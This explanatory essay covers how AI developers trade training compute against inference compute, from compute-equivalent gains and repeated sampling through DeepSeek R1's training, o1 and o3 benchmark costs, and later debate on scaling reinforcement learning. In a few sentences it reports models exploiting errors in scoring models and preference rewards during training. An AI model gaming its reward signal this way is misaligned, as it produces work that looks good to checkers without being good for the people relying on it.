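Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* applied the tradeoff to a company's total compute. If training a model with ten times more compute cuts the compute needed at use to a tenth, a company using 1 unit for training and 100 for running its model could switch to 10 and 10. Users would get the same quality from 20 units instead of 101. At this exchange rate, total compute is lowest when it is split equally between training and use. At Jones's rate, where ten times more training compute cuts compute at use by a factor of 15, training's share would be about 54%. The essay compared this with OpenAI's reported output of 100 billion tokens a day, or 36 trillion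 a year. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as producing 30 trillion, so training at that scale and a year of output would take similar amounts of compute.

### Measuring improvements in units of training compute

Forecasters who measure progress in training compute need to convert other improvements into the same unit. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed the compute-equivalent gain for this purpose in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with an added technique, and is estimated to need training compute C′ to reach the same score without it, the gain is C′/C.

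Davidson and colleagues applied this to published results for more than a dozen techniques introduced after pretraining, including access to a calculator or web browser, better prompts and further training on selected data. Most had gains above 5 on at least one benchmark, and some were above 20. Any extra training usually took less than 1% of the original compute. Many of the techniques added nothing to the cost of an answer, but some added a great deal:

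| Technique | Inference compute | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for a chain of thought | up to 10 times | over 9 on several benchmarks |
| LATS, an agent that searches over possible actions | about 80 times | over 10 in programming |
| A second model choosing among 100 solutions | 200 times | over 26 in school mathematics |
| AlphaCode making a million attempts instead of 1,000 | 1,000 times | over 100 in programming contests |

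Davidson had already cited the school mathematics result, which came from OpenAI, in his work on takeoff speeds. The 6-billion-parameter model took less compute to train than the 175-billion-parameter model it outperformed, but it used about seven times as much compute on each problem as the larger model used on a single answer. That figure includes the compute used by the copy of the small model that scored the solutions.

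These gains are rough, and probably too high on average. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results instead of running experiments, and researchers tend to publish benchmarks on which their technique looks good. The chain-of-thought figure comes from comparing Google's PaLM models, the largest of which was trained on too little text for its size. A better-trained large model would have been harder to match, and newer models did show smaller gains. The measure is also unreliable on tasks where more pretraining barely helps, because matching even a modest improvement would then take an enormous amount of training. For one combination of techniques on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, a simple extrapolation gave a gain of 1.2 million, which the team considered implausible.

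### Repeated attempts, with and without a checker

If a model solves a problem on 5% of its attempts, the chance that 50 independent attempts all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or 7.7%, so at least one succeeds 92.3% of the time. A user with a perfect checker can stop at the first correct answer and needs 18.5 attempts on average, counting the cases where all 50 fail.

Without a checker, the user has 50 answers, of which two or three are probably right, and has to choose.

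| How the user chooses among 50 answers | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| A perfect checker | 92% |
| A checker that accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones | 34% |
| At random | 5% |
| The most common answer, when the model makes one particular mistake 20% of the time | about 1% |

The second figure is the share of accepted answers that are right, 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.1). Voting works well when the model gives the right answer more often than any other, but if a particular mistake is more common, extra attempts make the vote more likely to pick that mistake.

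In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tested repeated sampling on five sets of problems, with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. They measured coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bugs in open-source software, the open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time, which combined two stronger models, solved 43%.

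If the model had a 15.9% chance on every fault, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. Coverage rises more slowly because problems differ. The model solves some nearly every time, some once in hundreds of attempts and others never. Brown and colleagues found that a simple formula usually describes the result:

c ≈ exp(ak^b)

Here c is coverage, k is the number of attempts, and a and b are negative numbers that depend on the model and the task. For the SWE-bench results, a curve through the figures for 1 and 250 attempts has a = −1.84 and b = −0.21. It predicts 27% coverage with five attempts, and the measured figure was 29.6%. The formula fits other tasks less well, particularly formal proofs.

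Those five attempts cost $10.80 for the whole benchmark, while single attempts with GPT-4o cost $39 and solved 24.0%, and single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $51 and solved 26.7%. The weaker model was therefore better value, as long as the software's own tests could identify the successful attempt.

Without such tests, the gains mostly disappeared. On MATH, the coverage of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. When Brown and colleagues chose one answer by voting or with a model trained to score answers, the biggest improvement over the same range was from 40.5% to 41.4%. They thought a better checker was possible, because over 90% of the 105 chains of thought they read that led to correct answers on school mathematics problems contained valid reasoning, even on problems the model rarely solved.

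More attempts cannot make up for something the model never learned. The Pythia models, which were trained on less code than the others, solved none of the programming-contest problems in 10,000 attempts. The tests used to check solutions were also imperfect. In 11.3% of the SWE-bench problems, the tests could give different results for the same solution, so a wrong answer might eventually pass by luck. The overall results were similar without these problems. For 35 of the 122 programming-contest problems that Brown and colleagues could check, the tests rejected known correct solutions.

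### Matching the method to the difficulty of the question

Brown and colleagues gave every problem the same number of independent attempts. In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) asked whether the same compute could do more if the method depended on the question. They tested a version of Google's PaLM 2 on the MATH benchmark, where they expected the model to have most of the knowledge it needed. They sorted the questions into five levels of difficulty by having the model attempt each one 2,048 times.

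They compared two ways to use extra compute. In one, the model repeatedly revises its answer. In the other, a second model scores each step of a partial solution, and a search keeps the most promising ones. Both methods needed special training. Existing models were poor at correcting themselves when asked to, and even a model trained to revise turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it kept revising. The team therefore used votes or scores to choose among the versions of an answer.

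On easy questions, revision worked best, because the first attempt usually took roughly the right approach. On harder questions, a mixture of revision and fresh starts worked best. Step-by-step search helped on questions of medium difficulty but made results worse on easy ones as the compute budget grew, because it began to find solutions that exploited errors in the scoring model, including some padded with repetitive steps and others only a step or two long. Choosing the best method for each level of difficulty gave about the same accuracy as simple repeated sampling while using as little as a quarter of the compute. That figure excludes the compute for the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty.

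On the hardest fifth of the questions, no method made much progress.

Snell and colleagues then compared the small model with one about 14 times larger that answered once. For a fair comparison, both options had to use the same total compute, including training. If the larger model has M times the parameters and both learn from the same text, the smaller one can use this many times its normal compute on each answer:

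M + 3 × (training tokens ÷ tokens produced in use) × (M − 1)

If a model will produce only 0.16 tokens in use for every training token, the saving on training lets the small model use about 258 times its normal compute per answer. If it will produce 22, the multiple is only about 16, because the saving is spread over many more answers. The small model with extra compute did better on easy and medium questions and when expected use was light, while the larger model was usually better on the hardest questions or when expected use was heavy. Snell and colleagues concluded that training compute and compute at use are not exchangeable one for one.

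Their comparison somewhat favours the small model, because they gave the larger one no additional training text, which left it weaker than the best model the same training compute could have produced. But later work found even larger effects in the same direction. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports that a model with 1 billion parameters outperformed one with 405 billion on a set of 500 MATH problems. The best method again depended on the model, the scorer and the difficulty of the problem.

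### Why projections gave the trade little weight

Davidson and colleagues wrote in December 2023 that there was "little focus in the AI forecasting literature" on improvements made after training. Forecasters could easily leave these out. A draft of Davidson's own takeoff model, for example, switched off the trade between training compute and the compute used to run a model. In *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a reviewer objected that the results were very sensitive to this trade and that developers would surely make it in practice. The reviewer also said they would not be shocked if a new chain-of-thought trick brought AI "rapidly over the finish line" within a few years.

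Given the published evidence, though, it was reasonable to give little weight to the trade between training and inference compute. For most language tasks, more inference compute could replace about a tenfold increase in training compute, which was small next to the 33,000-fold growth that Steinhardt expected by 2030. It also looked like a one-time gain, which would bring a given capability forward without speeding up later progress. The much larger gains required an easy way to check answers, and Villalobos and Atkinson did not expect many economically important tasks to have one.

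This evidence could not show how far training might improve a model's use of extra compute, because most of the studies added search, voting or repeated attempts to models trained to answer directly. Snell and colleagues had to train their model to revise its work, and they expected developers to build that ability into future models.

At least one projection allowed for a larger effect. In June 2024, three months before OpenAI released o1, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described a "test-time compute overhang" in his essay series *Situational Awareness*. As quoted in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, he asked what would happen if a model could use millions of tokens to think about a problem.

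## September 2024 to January 2025: models trained to reason at length

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of its reasoning model o1. In December it showed results from a successor, o3. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model called R1. OpenAI's announcements gave few details of how it trained its models, but DeepSeek published its method, so R1 gives the clearest view of how developers make a reasoning model.

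### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek first built an experimental model, R1-Zero, from the pretrained version of DeepSeek-V3, as described in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Developers usually start post-training by having the model imitate good answers. The team skipped this step because it suspected that human examples would limit what the model tried. The team's only instruction to the model was to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another.

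Training then consisted of 10,400 rounds of the same procedure:

1. The model attempts each of 32 problems 16 times. It picks its tokens partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A program scores every attempt by fixed rules. A correct final answer to a mathematics problem earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, while computer code has to pass a set of tests. Using the markers properly earns a separate reward.
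3. The program compares each attempt's reward with the average for the 16 attempts at the same problem.
4. It adjusts the model's parameters so that attempts with above-average rewards become more probable and the others less probable.

Over the whole run, the model made about 5.3 million attempts. The method's name, group relative policy optimization, comes from the comparison with the group. For an attempt with reward r, the result of that comparison is the advantage A:

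A = (r − average reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

The adjustment in the last step aims to increase this quantity, averaged over the attempts:

min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD

ρ is the probability that the adjusted model would write the attempt, divided by the probability before the adjustment. Clip(ρ) is the same ratio held within fixed limits, so that raising a successful attempt's probability past the limit in one adjustment brings no further gain. D measures how far the model has moved from a reference copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for moving. Guo and colleagues set β at only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy every 400 rounds, so the model could change a lot over the full run.

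Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and the model makes four attempts.

| Attempt | Answer | Reward | Reward minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 1 | +0.75 | +1.73 |
| 2 | 17 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 3 | 144 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 17 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.58 |

The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Leaving out the limits and the penalty, the quantity to increase is

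¼ × (1.73ρ₁ − 0.58ρ₂ − 0.58ρ₃ − 0.58ρ₄)

Before any adjustment, every ρ is 1 and the total is zero. If the program changes the parameters so that attempt 1 becomes 10% more probable and the others 10% less probable, the total rises to 0.087. Training reinforces the 12 because it uses an answer key, whereas a vote among these four answers would have picked 17.

If two of the four attempts had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1. With three right, each correct attempt would have got +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. A rare success therefore has a larger effect than a common one. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, every reward would have equalled the average and the model would have learned nothing from the problem. Making more attempts reduces this risk. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 19% with four attempts and 56%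 with 16. More attempts don't help if the model never solves the problem, so the method depends on pretraining having already made the model able to solve it at least occasionally.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so training reinforces every token of a correct attempt equally, including any wrong turns. Training distinguishes useful habits from useless ones only over many problems, because useful habits appear more often in correct attempts.

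Proximal policy optimization, an older and widely used method, is meant to be more precise because it trains another model, usually of similar size, to predict the eventual reward from an unfinished answer. The team's longer preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), explains that this works badly for long chains of thought because a model that goes back over its work may contradict its opening, which makes the opening a poor guide to the result. The older method also penalises departures from the reference copy token by token, which can discourage long answers. In a test on the MATH problems with a smaller model, proximal policy optimization came close to DeepSeek's method after careful tuning, so the group comparison mainly saves computing and effort.

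Guo and colleagues also chose not to use a trained model to score the reasoning problems, because they had seen models learn to exploit such scorers during long training runs. Snell and colleagues had found the same problem when they searched for solutions that a scoring model rated highly. Fixed rules are harder to exploit, but they limit which problems can be used for training. The problems for R1's reasoning training included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 from programming contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic puzzles. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it had no easy way to check them.

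### Higher scores and longer answers

The team tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students in which every answer is a whole number. On a single attempt, the model solved 15.6% of the problems at the start of training and 77.9% by the end. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised the final score to 86.7%. Both final scores are well above the average human competitor's.

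The model's answers grew steadily longer over the same period, from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The reward did not favour length, but longer attempts evidently succeeded more often, so training made them more common. The model also checked earlier steps and switched between approaches more often. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in passages where the model reconsidered its work.

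Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length entirely to the model's own adaptation, but their settings also contributed. They cut off any attempt at 32,768 tokens until round 8,200, then raised the limit to 65,536, and both length and accuracy jumped. The model had also seen a lot of mathematics and code in pretraining, including web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models, so it did not have to learn every habit of reasoning from scratch. In 2025, researchers studied how much the later training added and how much it drew on abilities the model already had.

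R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. To make the public model, R1, DeepSeek first trained the same base model on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then repeated the reinforcement learning with an extra reward for keeping to one language. It then trained the model on about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 of these were reasoning problems, for which DeepSeek kept only correct solutions. A last round of reinforcement learning added rewards from models trained to score helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek used these preference rewards for only the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because the model began to exploit them when trained on them for longer.

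This extra work raised the AIME score by only two points, to 79.8%, so most of R1's mathematical skill was already present in a model that had learned from automatic checks alone. The score on AlpacaEval, which tests how well a model follows everyday instructions, rose from 24.7% to 87.6%.

DeepSeek also reported where the method had done little. R1 was not much better at software engineering than the non-reasoning model DeepSeek-V3, because testing each attempt took so long that the team did little reinforcement learning on such tasks. The team also could not devise a dependable rule for scoring writing.

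### What training added to "think step by step"

For years, people had prompted language models to write out chains of thought by adding a line such as "Let's think step by step" to the question. This method draws on the explanations a model saw in pretraining, which usually leave out the writer's false starts and checks. The models of 2023 also tended to get stuck in long chains, and the model that Snell and colleagues trained to revise its answers often changed correct answers to incorrect ones.

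Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks rewards any text that leads to a correct answer, including text that notices a mistake and starts again. R1-Zero so learned to use far longer chains of thought productively. Its final limit was 65,536 tokens, which would take a human a little over two hours to think through at the rate Steinhardt assumed, 500 tokens a minute.

R1 also writes less on simple problems and more on hard ones, without the separate measurement of difficulty that Snell and colleagues needed. It still writes too much on some easy questions. Prompting also matters less than it did. Worked examples in the prompt helped earlier models, but *DeepSeek-R1* reports that they consistently make R1 worse and recommends simply stating the problem.

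### OpenAI's results for o1

OpenAI had reported a similar jump on the same contest four months before DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compared o1 and the early o1-preview with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time.

| Model | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, vote among 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3% | 13.4% |
| o1-preview | 44.6% | 56.7% |
| o1 | 74.4% | 83.3% |

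These figures come from the announcement's appendix; its main text gives 12% for GPT-4o. Choosing answers by a vote among 64 attempts raised GPT-4o's score by only four points, while a single attempt by o1 scored 65 points higher than a single attempt by GPT-4o. The comparison does not hold compute equal. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting and did not say how many tokens it wrote.

The older techniques still raised scores when combined with the new training. When OpenAI had o1 make 1,000 attempts at each problem and used a trained scorer to choose among them, the score rose to 93%. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, under the contestants' limit of 50 submissions per problem. The model scored 213 points, near the middle of the human field. It would have scored 156 if OpenAI had picked the submissions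 at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, because OpenAI could then rely on the contest's own tests to pick out the best attempts.

The best-known part of the announcement was a pair of charts plotting o1's accuracy on AIME problems against compute. One chart shows the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other shows the compute the model used while answering. Accuracy rises smoothly in both. The horizontal axes are logarithmic and unnumbered.

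### How to read a logarithmic compute chart

On an ordinary axis, equal distances stand for equal amounts. On a logarithmic axis they stand for equal multiples, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. A straight line on a chart with compute on such an axis means that

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

where b is the number of percentage points gained for each tenfold increase in compute.

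Suppose a model scores 40% at a cost of 1 cent per question, and b is 20, so each tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. It scores 60% at 10 cents and 80% at $1. The first 20 points cost an extra 9 cents per question, and the next 20 cost an extra 90 cents. Each additional point raises the cost per question by about 12%. Returns to spending therefore diminish sharply, even though the line looks like steady progress.

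Whether those returns are poor in practice depends on the starting cost. Few customers would notice a tenfold increase from a tenth of a cent to a cent, but an increase from $1,000 to $10,000 would rule out most uses. A tenfold drop in the price of compute would also let the model in this example gain 20 points for the same money.

A straight-line rise in scores also has to end, since no model can score more than 100%. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, observes in its notes to the *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores typically level off as a model reasons for longer.

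OpenAI left the numbers off the axes of its o1 charts, so they show that more compute helped but not how much compute any score required. Readers also can't use them to compare training with inference, although the two charts look alike. A commenter on *o1 a technical primer*, a LessWrong post, warned that the two compute axes probably cover wildly different amounts, since a company can spend tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on training and stay in business. Improving a score through training is also a one-time expense, while improving it through inference adds an expense to every answer. In 2025, researchers tried to work out what the slopes of the charts implied.

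### o3 and the price of a score

Three months later, tests of o3 provided the figures that the o1 charts lacked. The ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of the model on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few before-and-after pairs of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. Most people find the puzzles easy, but according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5% in 2024.

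At OpenAI's direction, ARC Prize ran o3 at two levels of compute. The results below are for 100 puzzles that it had not published.

| | Low compute | High compute |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Attempts per puzzle | 6 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per puzzle | 335,000 | 57 million |
| Minutes per puzzle | 1.3 | 13.8 |
| Cost per puzzle | $26 | $4,560 |

In both cases, dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 per attempt. The extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones, so the high-compute result combines a trained reasoning model with the repeated sampling used in earlier years.

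A 172-fold increase in compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or 5.3 points for each tenfold increase. If that rate had held, reaching 97.5% would have taken another 80-fold increase and cost about $360,000 per puzzle.

ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle, so the model cost about 5 times as much as a person at low compute and about 900 times as much at high compute. In 2023, Davidson had discussed only in a footnote the case where the first system able to do a task costs more than a person.

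The result also cast doubt on the 2023 conversion from tokens to human work. At 500 tokens a minute, 335,000 tokens is 11 hours of thought and 57 million is 79 days without a break. A forecaster using that conversion would have credited o3 with more than a fifth of a year of nonstop work on one puzzle that a person solved for $5.

The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts. In a post with the same title as ARC Prize's, Willison recorded the original estimate of $6,677 for 400 public puzzles at low compute. At that rate, about $60 per million tokens, each unpublished puzzle cost $20. By the spring of 2025, Data Phoenix's *The newly released ARC-AGI-2 brings new challenges for reasoning models* put the cost per puzzle at around $200, using the price of o1-pro, a more expensive OpenAI model. ARC Prize's current figure of $26 uses the price of o3-pro, $80 per million tokens. All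 three figures are for the same amount of compute. OpenAI never gave the preview a list price, because the o3 it released in April 2025 was a different version.

The version released to customers four months after the preview also scored lower. The Decoder reported 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI had trained the preview on 75% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public training set, and ARC Prize could not measure the effect because it had no version without that training. The preview showed what was possible with familiar puzzle types and a very large budget.

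In 2026, models passed the preview's best score for less than a dollar per puzzle. ARC Prize's results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, circulated as *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, give it 88.0% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.67 per puzzle with low reasoning and 92.5% at $2.33 with maximum reasoning. The lower price is about 1/6,800 of what o3 cost to score 87.5%, and it brings the cost ratio down to 0.13. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5%. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives no dollar figure but describes the cost as only slightly higher than that of earlier leading models, which puts it far below $360,000. Within two years, better models had shifted the whole line upwards and made extrapolation along the old one useless.

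This steep fall is weak evidence about costs in general, because the puzzle format dates from 2019 and developers had had years to practise on it by 2026. A later section covers how costs have changed for other work.

More reasoning can also make a task cheaper. ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's current test, puts a model in unfamiliar games without telling it the rules. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reports that Astra, using the standard set-up, scored 35.2% for $49,791 with reasoning switched off and 62.7% for $26,098 with reasoning at its maximum. A likely explanation is that a model that plans well needs fewer moves, and each move costs money.

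### How observers reacted

The first responses to o1 mixed excitement with requests for more evidence. In Floris van Doorn's (2024) forum thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"*, Jason Rute wrote that the approach strongly reminded him of what already worked for computer-checked proofs, where programs search for a proof and improve through reinforcement learning. He called it exciting and asked for tests on more kinds of mathematics. *OpenAI o1*, a post from the day of release, reported that the evaluation group METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the models' capabilities in the time it had with them. ARC Prize was more reserved after its own test of o1, asking why a model with such impressive mathematics scores did only modestly on ARC-AGI, and whether the approach would scale.

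François Chollet, who devised ARC-AGI, had long argued that larger language models would not learn to handle new problems. In December 2024, he wrote in ARC Prize's article on o3 that "all intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3", and that no amount of extra compute would have got the same results from GPT-4. He expected the cost of such results to become competitive with human work fairly soon, and on ARC-AGI it since has.

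Chollet still did not consider o3 to be artificial general intelligence. Even at high compute, it failed about 9% of the public puzzles, including some that people find easy. He predicted that it might score below 30% on a harder version of the test, ARC-AGI-2. The o3 that OpenAI released scored under 3%, but Claude Opus 5 reached 90.4% in July 2026.

His explanation of how o3 worked has held up less well. He guessed that it searched through many possible chains of thought while another model judged them, and thought such a system would depend on examples of reasoning labelled by human experts. A month later, R1-Zero scored about as well as o1 on AIME without a judging model or human examples of reasoning. This removed one reason to expect that the supply of experts would limit progress, though it does not establish how OpenAI built o3.

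Other doubts concerned cost. Toby Ord, an AI researcher cited in BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 model might be costlier to run than originally estimated*, pointed out that o3 needed 1,024 attempts at each puzzle to get its best score. Even an expensive model might cost less per hour than a human contractor, but it wouldn't save money if it had to do the job a thousand times.

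## 2025: what reinforcement learning added and how far it scales

Forecasters who measured progress in training compute needed to express the gains from reasoning as an equivalent increase in pretraining. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated that learning to reason raised a model's scores on mathematics and science tests as much as roughly ten times the pretraining compute would have.

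### A gain worth ten times the pretraining

Ho and Berg used the compute-equivalent gain, a measure Davidson and colleagues proposed in 2023. They took models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores. They used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model's score, then divided that by the pretraining compute of the model the reasoning model was probably built on. Suppose the curve passes through 50% at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and 70% at 2 × 10²⁶. If the starting model scores 50% and its reasoning version scores 70%, the gain is 10.

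On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute about 9-fold. Gains on the hardest MATH problems and a mock version of the AIME contest were of the same order of magnitude. Ho and Berg compared Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and estimated a gain of between 1-fold and 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to training compute. Since OpenAI had increased pretraining compute about 100-fold with each generation of GPT, reasoning was equivalent to about half a generation on these tests.

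The estimate is rough because each curve is based on few models, and the later models in a family also had better pretraining methods. Those improvements are counted as effects of compute, which makes extra compute look more useful than it is and so tends to understate the gain from reasoning. On the other hand, reasoning training helps most on tasks with answers that are easy to check, as these benchmarks have.

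### Better training or longer answers

Part of the gain came from generating more tokens. Ho and Berg measured the gain with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking on and off, then divided one by the other to separate the effects of training and longer thinking, which were about equal. The two effects multiply, so a tenfold total gain would mean about 3.2-fold from each. But even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain that Ho and Berg credited to training came from longer answers.

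Two months later, Toby Ord corrected for this in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* by plotting scores from the same data against the number of tokens written, with tokens on a logarithmic axis. The results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's different settings fall roughly on a straight line, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's result lies slightly below it. The vertical gap is the improvement at an equal number of tokens, which Ord credits to training. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

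| Benchmark | Points from training | Points from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

All three rows come from one pair of models, and the comparison assumes that reinforcement learning accounts for the difference between them. Anthropic described Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking only as an "upgraded version" of its predecessor. If Anthropic had made other improvements too, reinforcement learning would deserve even less credit than the second column gives it, which would strengthen Ord's case. The straight line is a bigger problem, because the actual trend must level off as scores approach 0% or 100%. Ord acknowledges that ignoring this exaggerates the mock AIME result. When he used S-shaped curves for that test, longer answers still contributed substantially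 more than reinforcement learning.

Ord's disagreement with Ho and Berg is also smaller than it looks, because they divided a multiple of compute while he divided percentage points. Neither split measures what would have happened without the training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens, so most of the 28 points on MATH needed both the training and the longer answers.

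Ord's split is more useful for estimating how much computing reasoning models need. He estimates that the first ones took about 1% more computing to train than their base models, while reaching their best scores could take 30 times as much computing per answer.

### Is more reinforcement learning worth the cost?

Later models were trained with much more reinforcement learning. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated its effect from OpenAI's two o1 charts. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes, but he judged that each axis covers a factor of almost exactly 100. Over that range, more inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, or 30 points for each tenfold increase. More reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%, roughly half as much. By this estimate, going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much reinforcement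 learning.

The result is sensitive to small errors in reading the charts. A rise from 33% to 66% is 16.5 points per tenfold increase, and at that rate a 60-point gain takes about 4,300 times more training, not 10,000. Ord found some support for the larger figure in a later OpenAI chart, where the score rose from about 26% to 88% over four tenfold increases. He also found that o1 needed about three times as many tokens to match o3, which had about ten times as much reinforcement learning. A similar gap between o3 and GPT-5 is weaker evidence, because he had to assume that GPT-5's training had grown tenfold again.

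Ord then estimated what it would take to match a full GPT generation. He took a 100-fold increase in pretraining to be worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, and therefore about a million times more reinforcement learning. The Hex results from Jones, whom Ord cites, imply a smaller number. In those results, a tenfold increase in training compute is worth 15 times more compute during play, so a 100-fold increase is worth 225 times more. Squaring 225, as Ord's estimate squares 1,000, gives about 50,000 times more reinforcement learning.

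Either figure would be discouraging if reinforcement learning had started out expensive, but it began as a tiny part of training. R1-Zero's took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, according to Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. A tenfold increase costs little at first and a great deal later:

| Reinforcement learning, relative to pretraining | Total before | Total after a tenfold increase | Growth in training compute |
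|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.10 | 1.09 times |
| 10% | 1.10 | 2.00 | 1.8 times |
| 100% | 2.00 | 11.00 | 5.5 times |

A chart xAI showed in July 2025 suggested that its Grok 4 had reached the last row. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind, and that one more tenfold increase would end the cheap gains.

He attributes the poor returns to how little the model learns from each attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a separate training signal from every token of text, but an automatic check shows only whether the attempt succeeded. That is at most one bit of information for a chain of thought that may run to tens of thousands of tokens.

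Jean-Stanislas Denain replied in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agreeing that longer answers are often the more efficient choice for a task the model can already do, and that reinforcement learning helps largely by making longer answers useful. But he thought a few points read from charts without units were too little evidence for the 10,000-fold figure. He also thought training methods had probably improved since o1 and o3. OpenAI had little reason to economise on reinforcement learning while it was such a small part of the total cost, and much of the later effort went into new subjects. He expected falling prices to make the recurring cost of long answers temporary.

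### Curves with a ceiling

For evidence that better methods matter, Denain pointed to the study by Khatri and colleagues, in which one training method improved more than twice as fast as the one DeepSeek had used. They spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how reinforcement learning scales, mostly on mathematics problems and a model with 8 billion parameters. For a fixed model and set of problems, they found that this curve fits well:

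R = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the score after C units of compute, R₀ is the starting score and A is the ceiling. M is the compute needed for half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, a model might start at 20% with a ceiling of 60%, where M is 4,000 GPU-hours and B is 1.

| GPU-hours | Score |
|---|---|
| 400 | 23.6% |
| 4,000 | 40.0% |
| 40,000 | 56.4% |
| 400,000 | 59.6% |

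The first two tenfold increases each add 16.4 points, so a straight line through the first three results would put the fourth at 73%.

Khatri and colleagues used the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their largest run to predict performance over the next 50,000, and the prediction was close. They also found that the performance ceiling depends on the training method. In one comparison, doing the model's final calculations at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Training with a limit of 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed progress at first but raised the ceiling. Many other popular adjustments mostly changed how fast the model approached its ceiling. A larger model, Llama 4 Scout, outperformed the small one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

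So the increase in reinforcement learning compute needed to match a given increase in inference compute probably isn't fixed. It depends on the method, the size of the model and how close the run is to its performance ceiling. Ord's figure could be far too pessimistic for a developer that keeps improving its methods, but a developer that only runs the same method for longer will eventually stop seeing even logarithmic gains.

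### Measurements from 2026

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports smooth gains from reinforcement learning on a commercial model. Accuracy on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of training steps, and accuracy on unseen problems rose too. Meta penalised long thinking during training. On AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its answers again.

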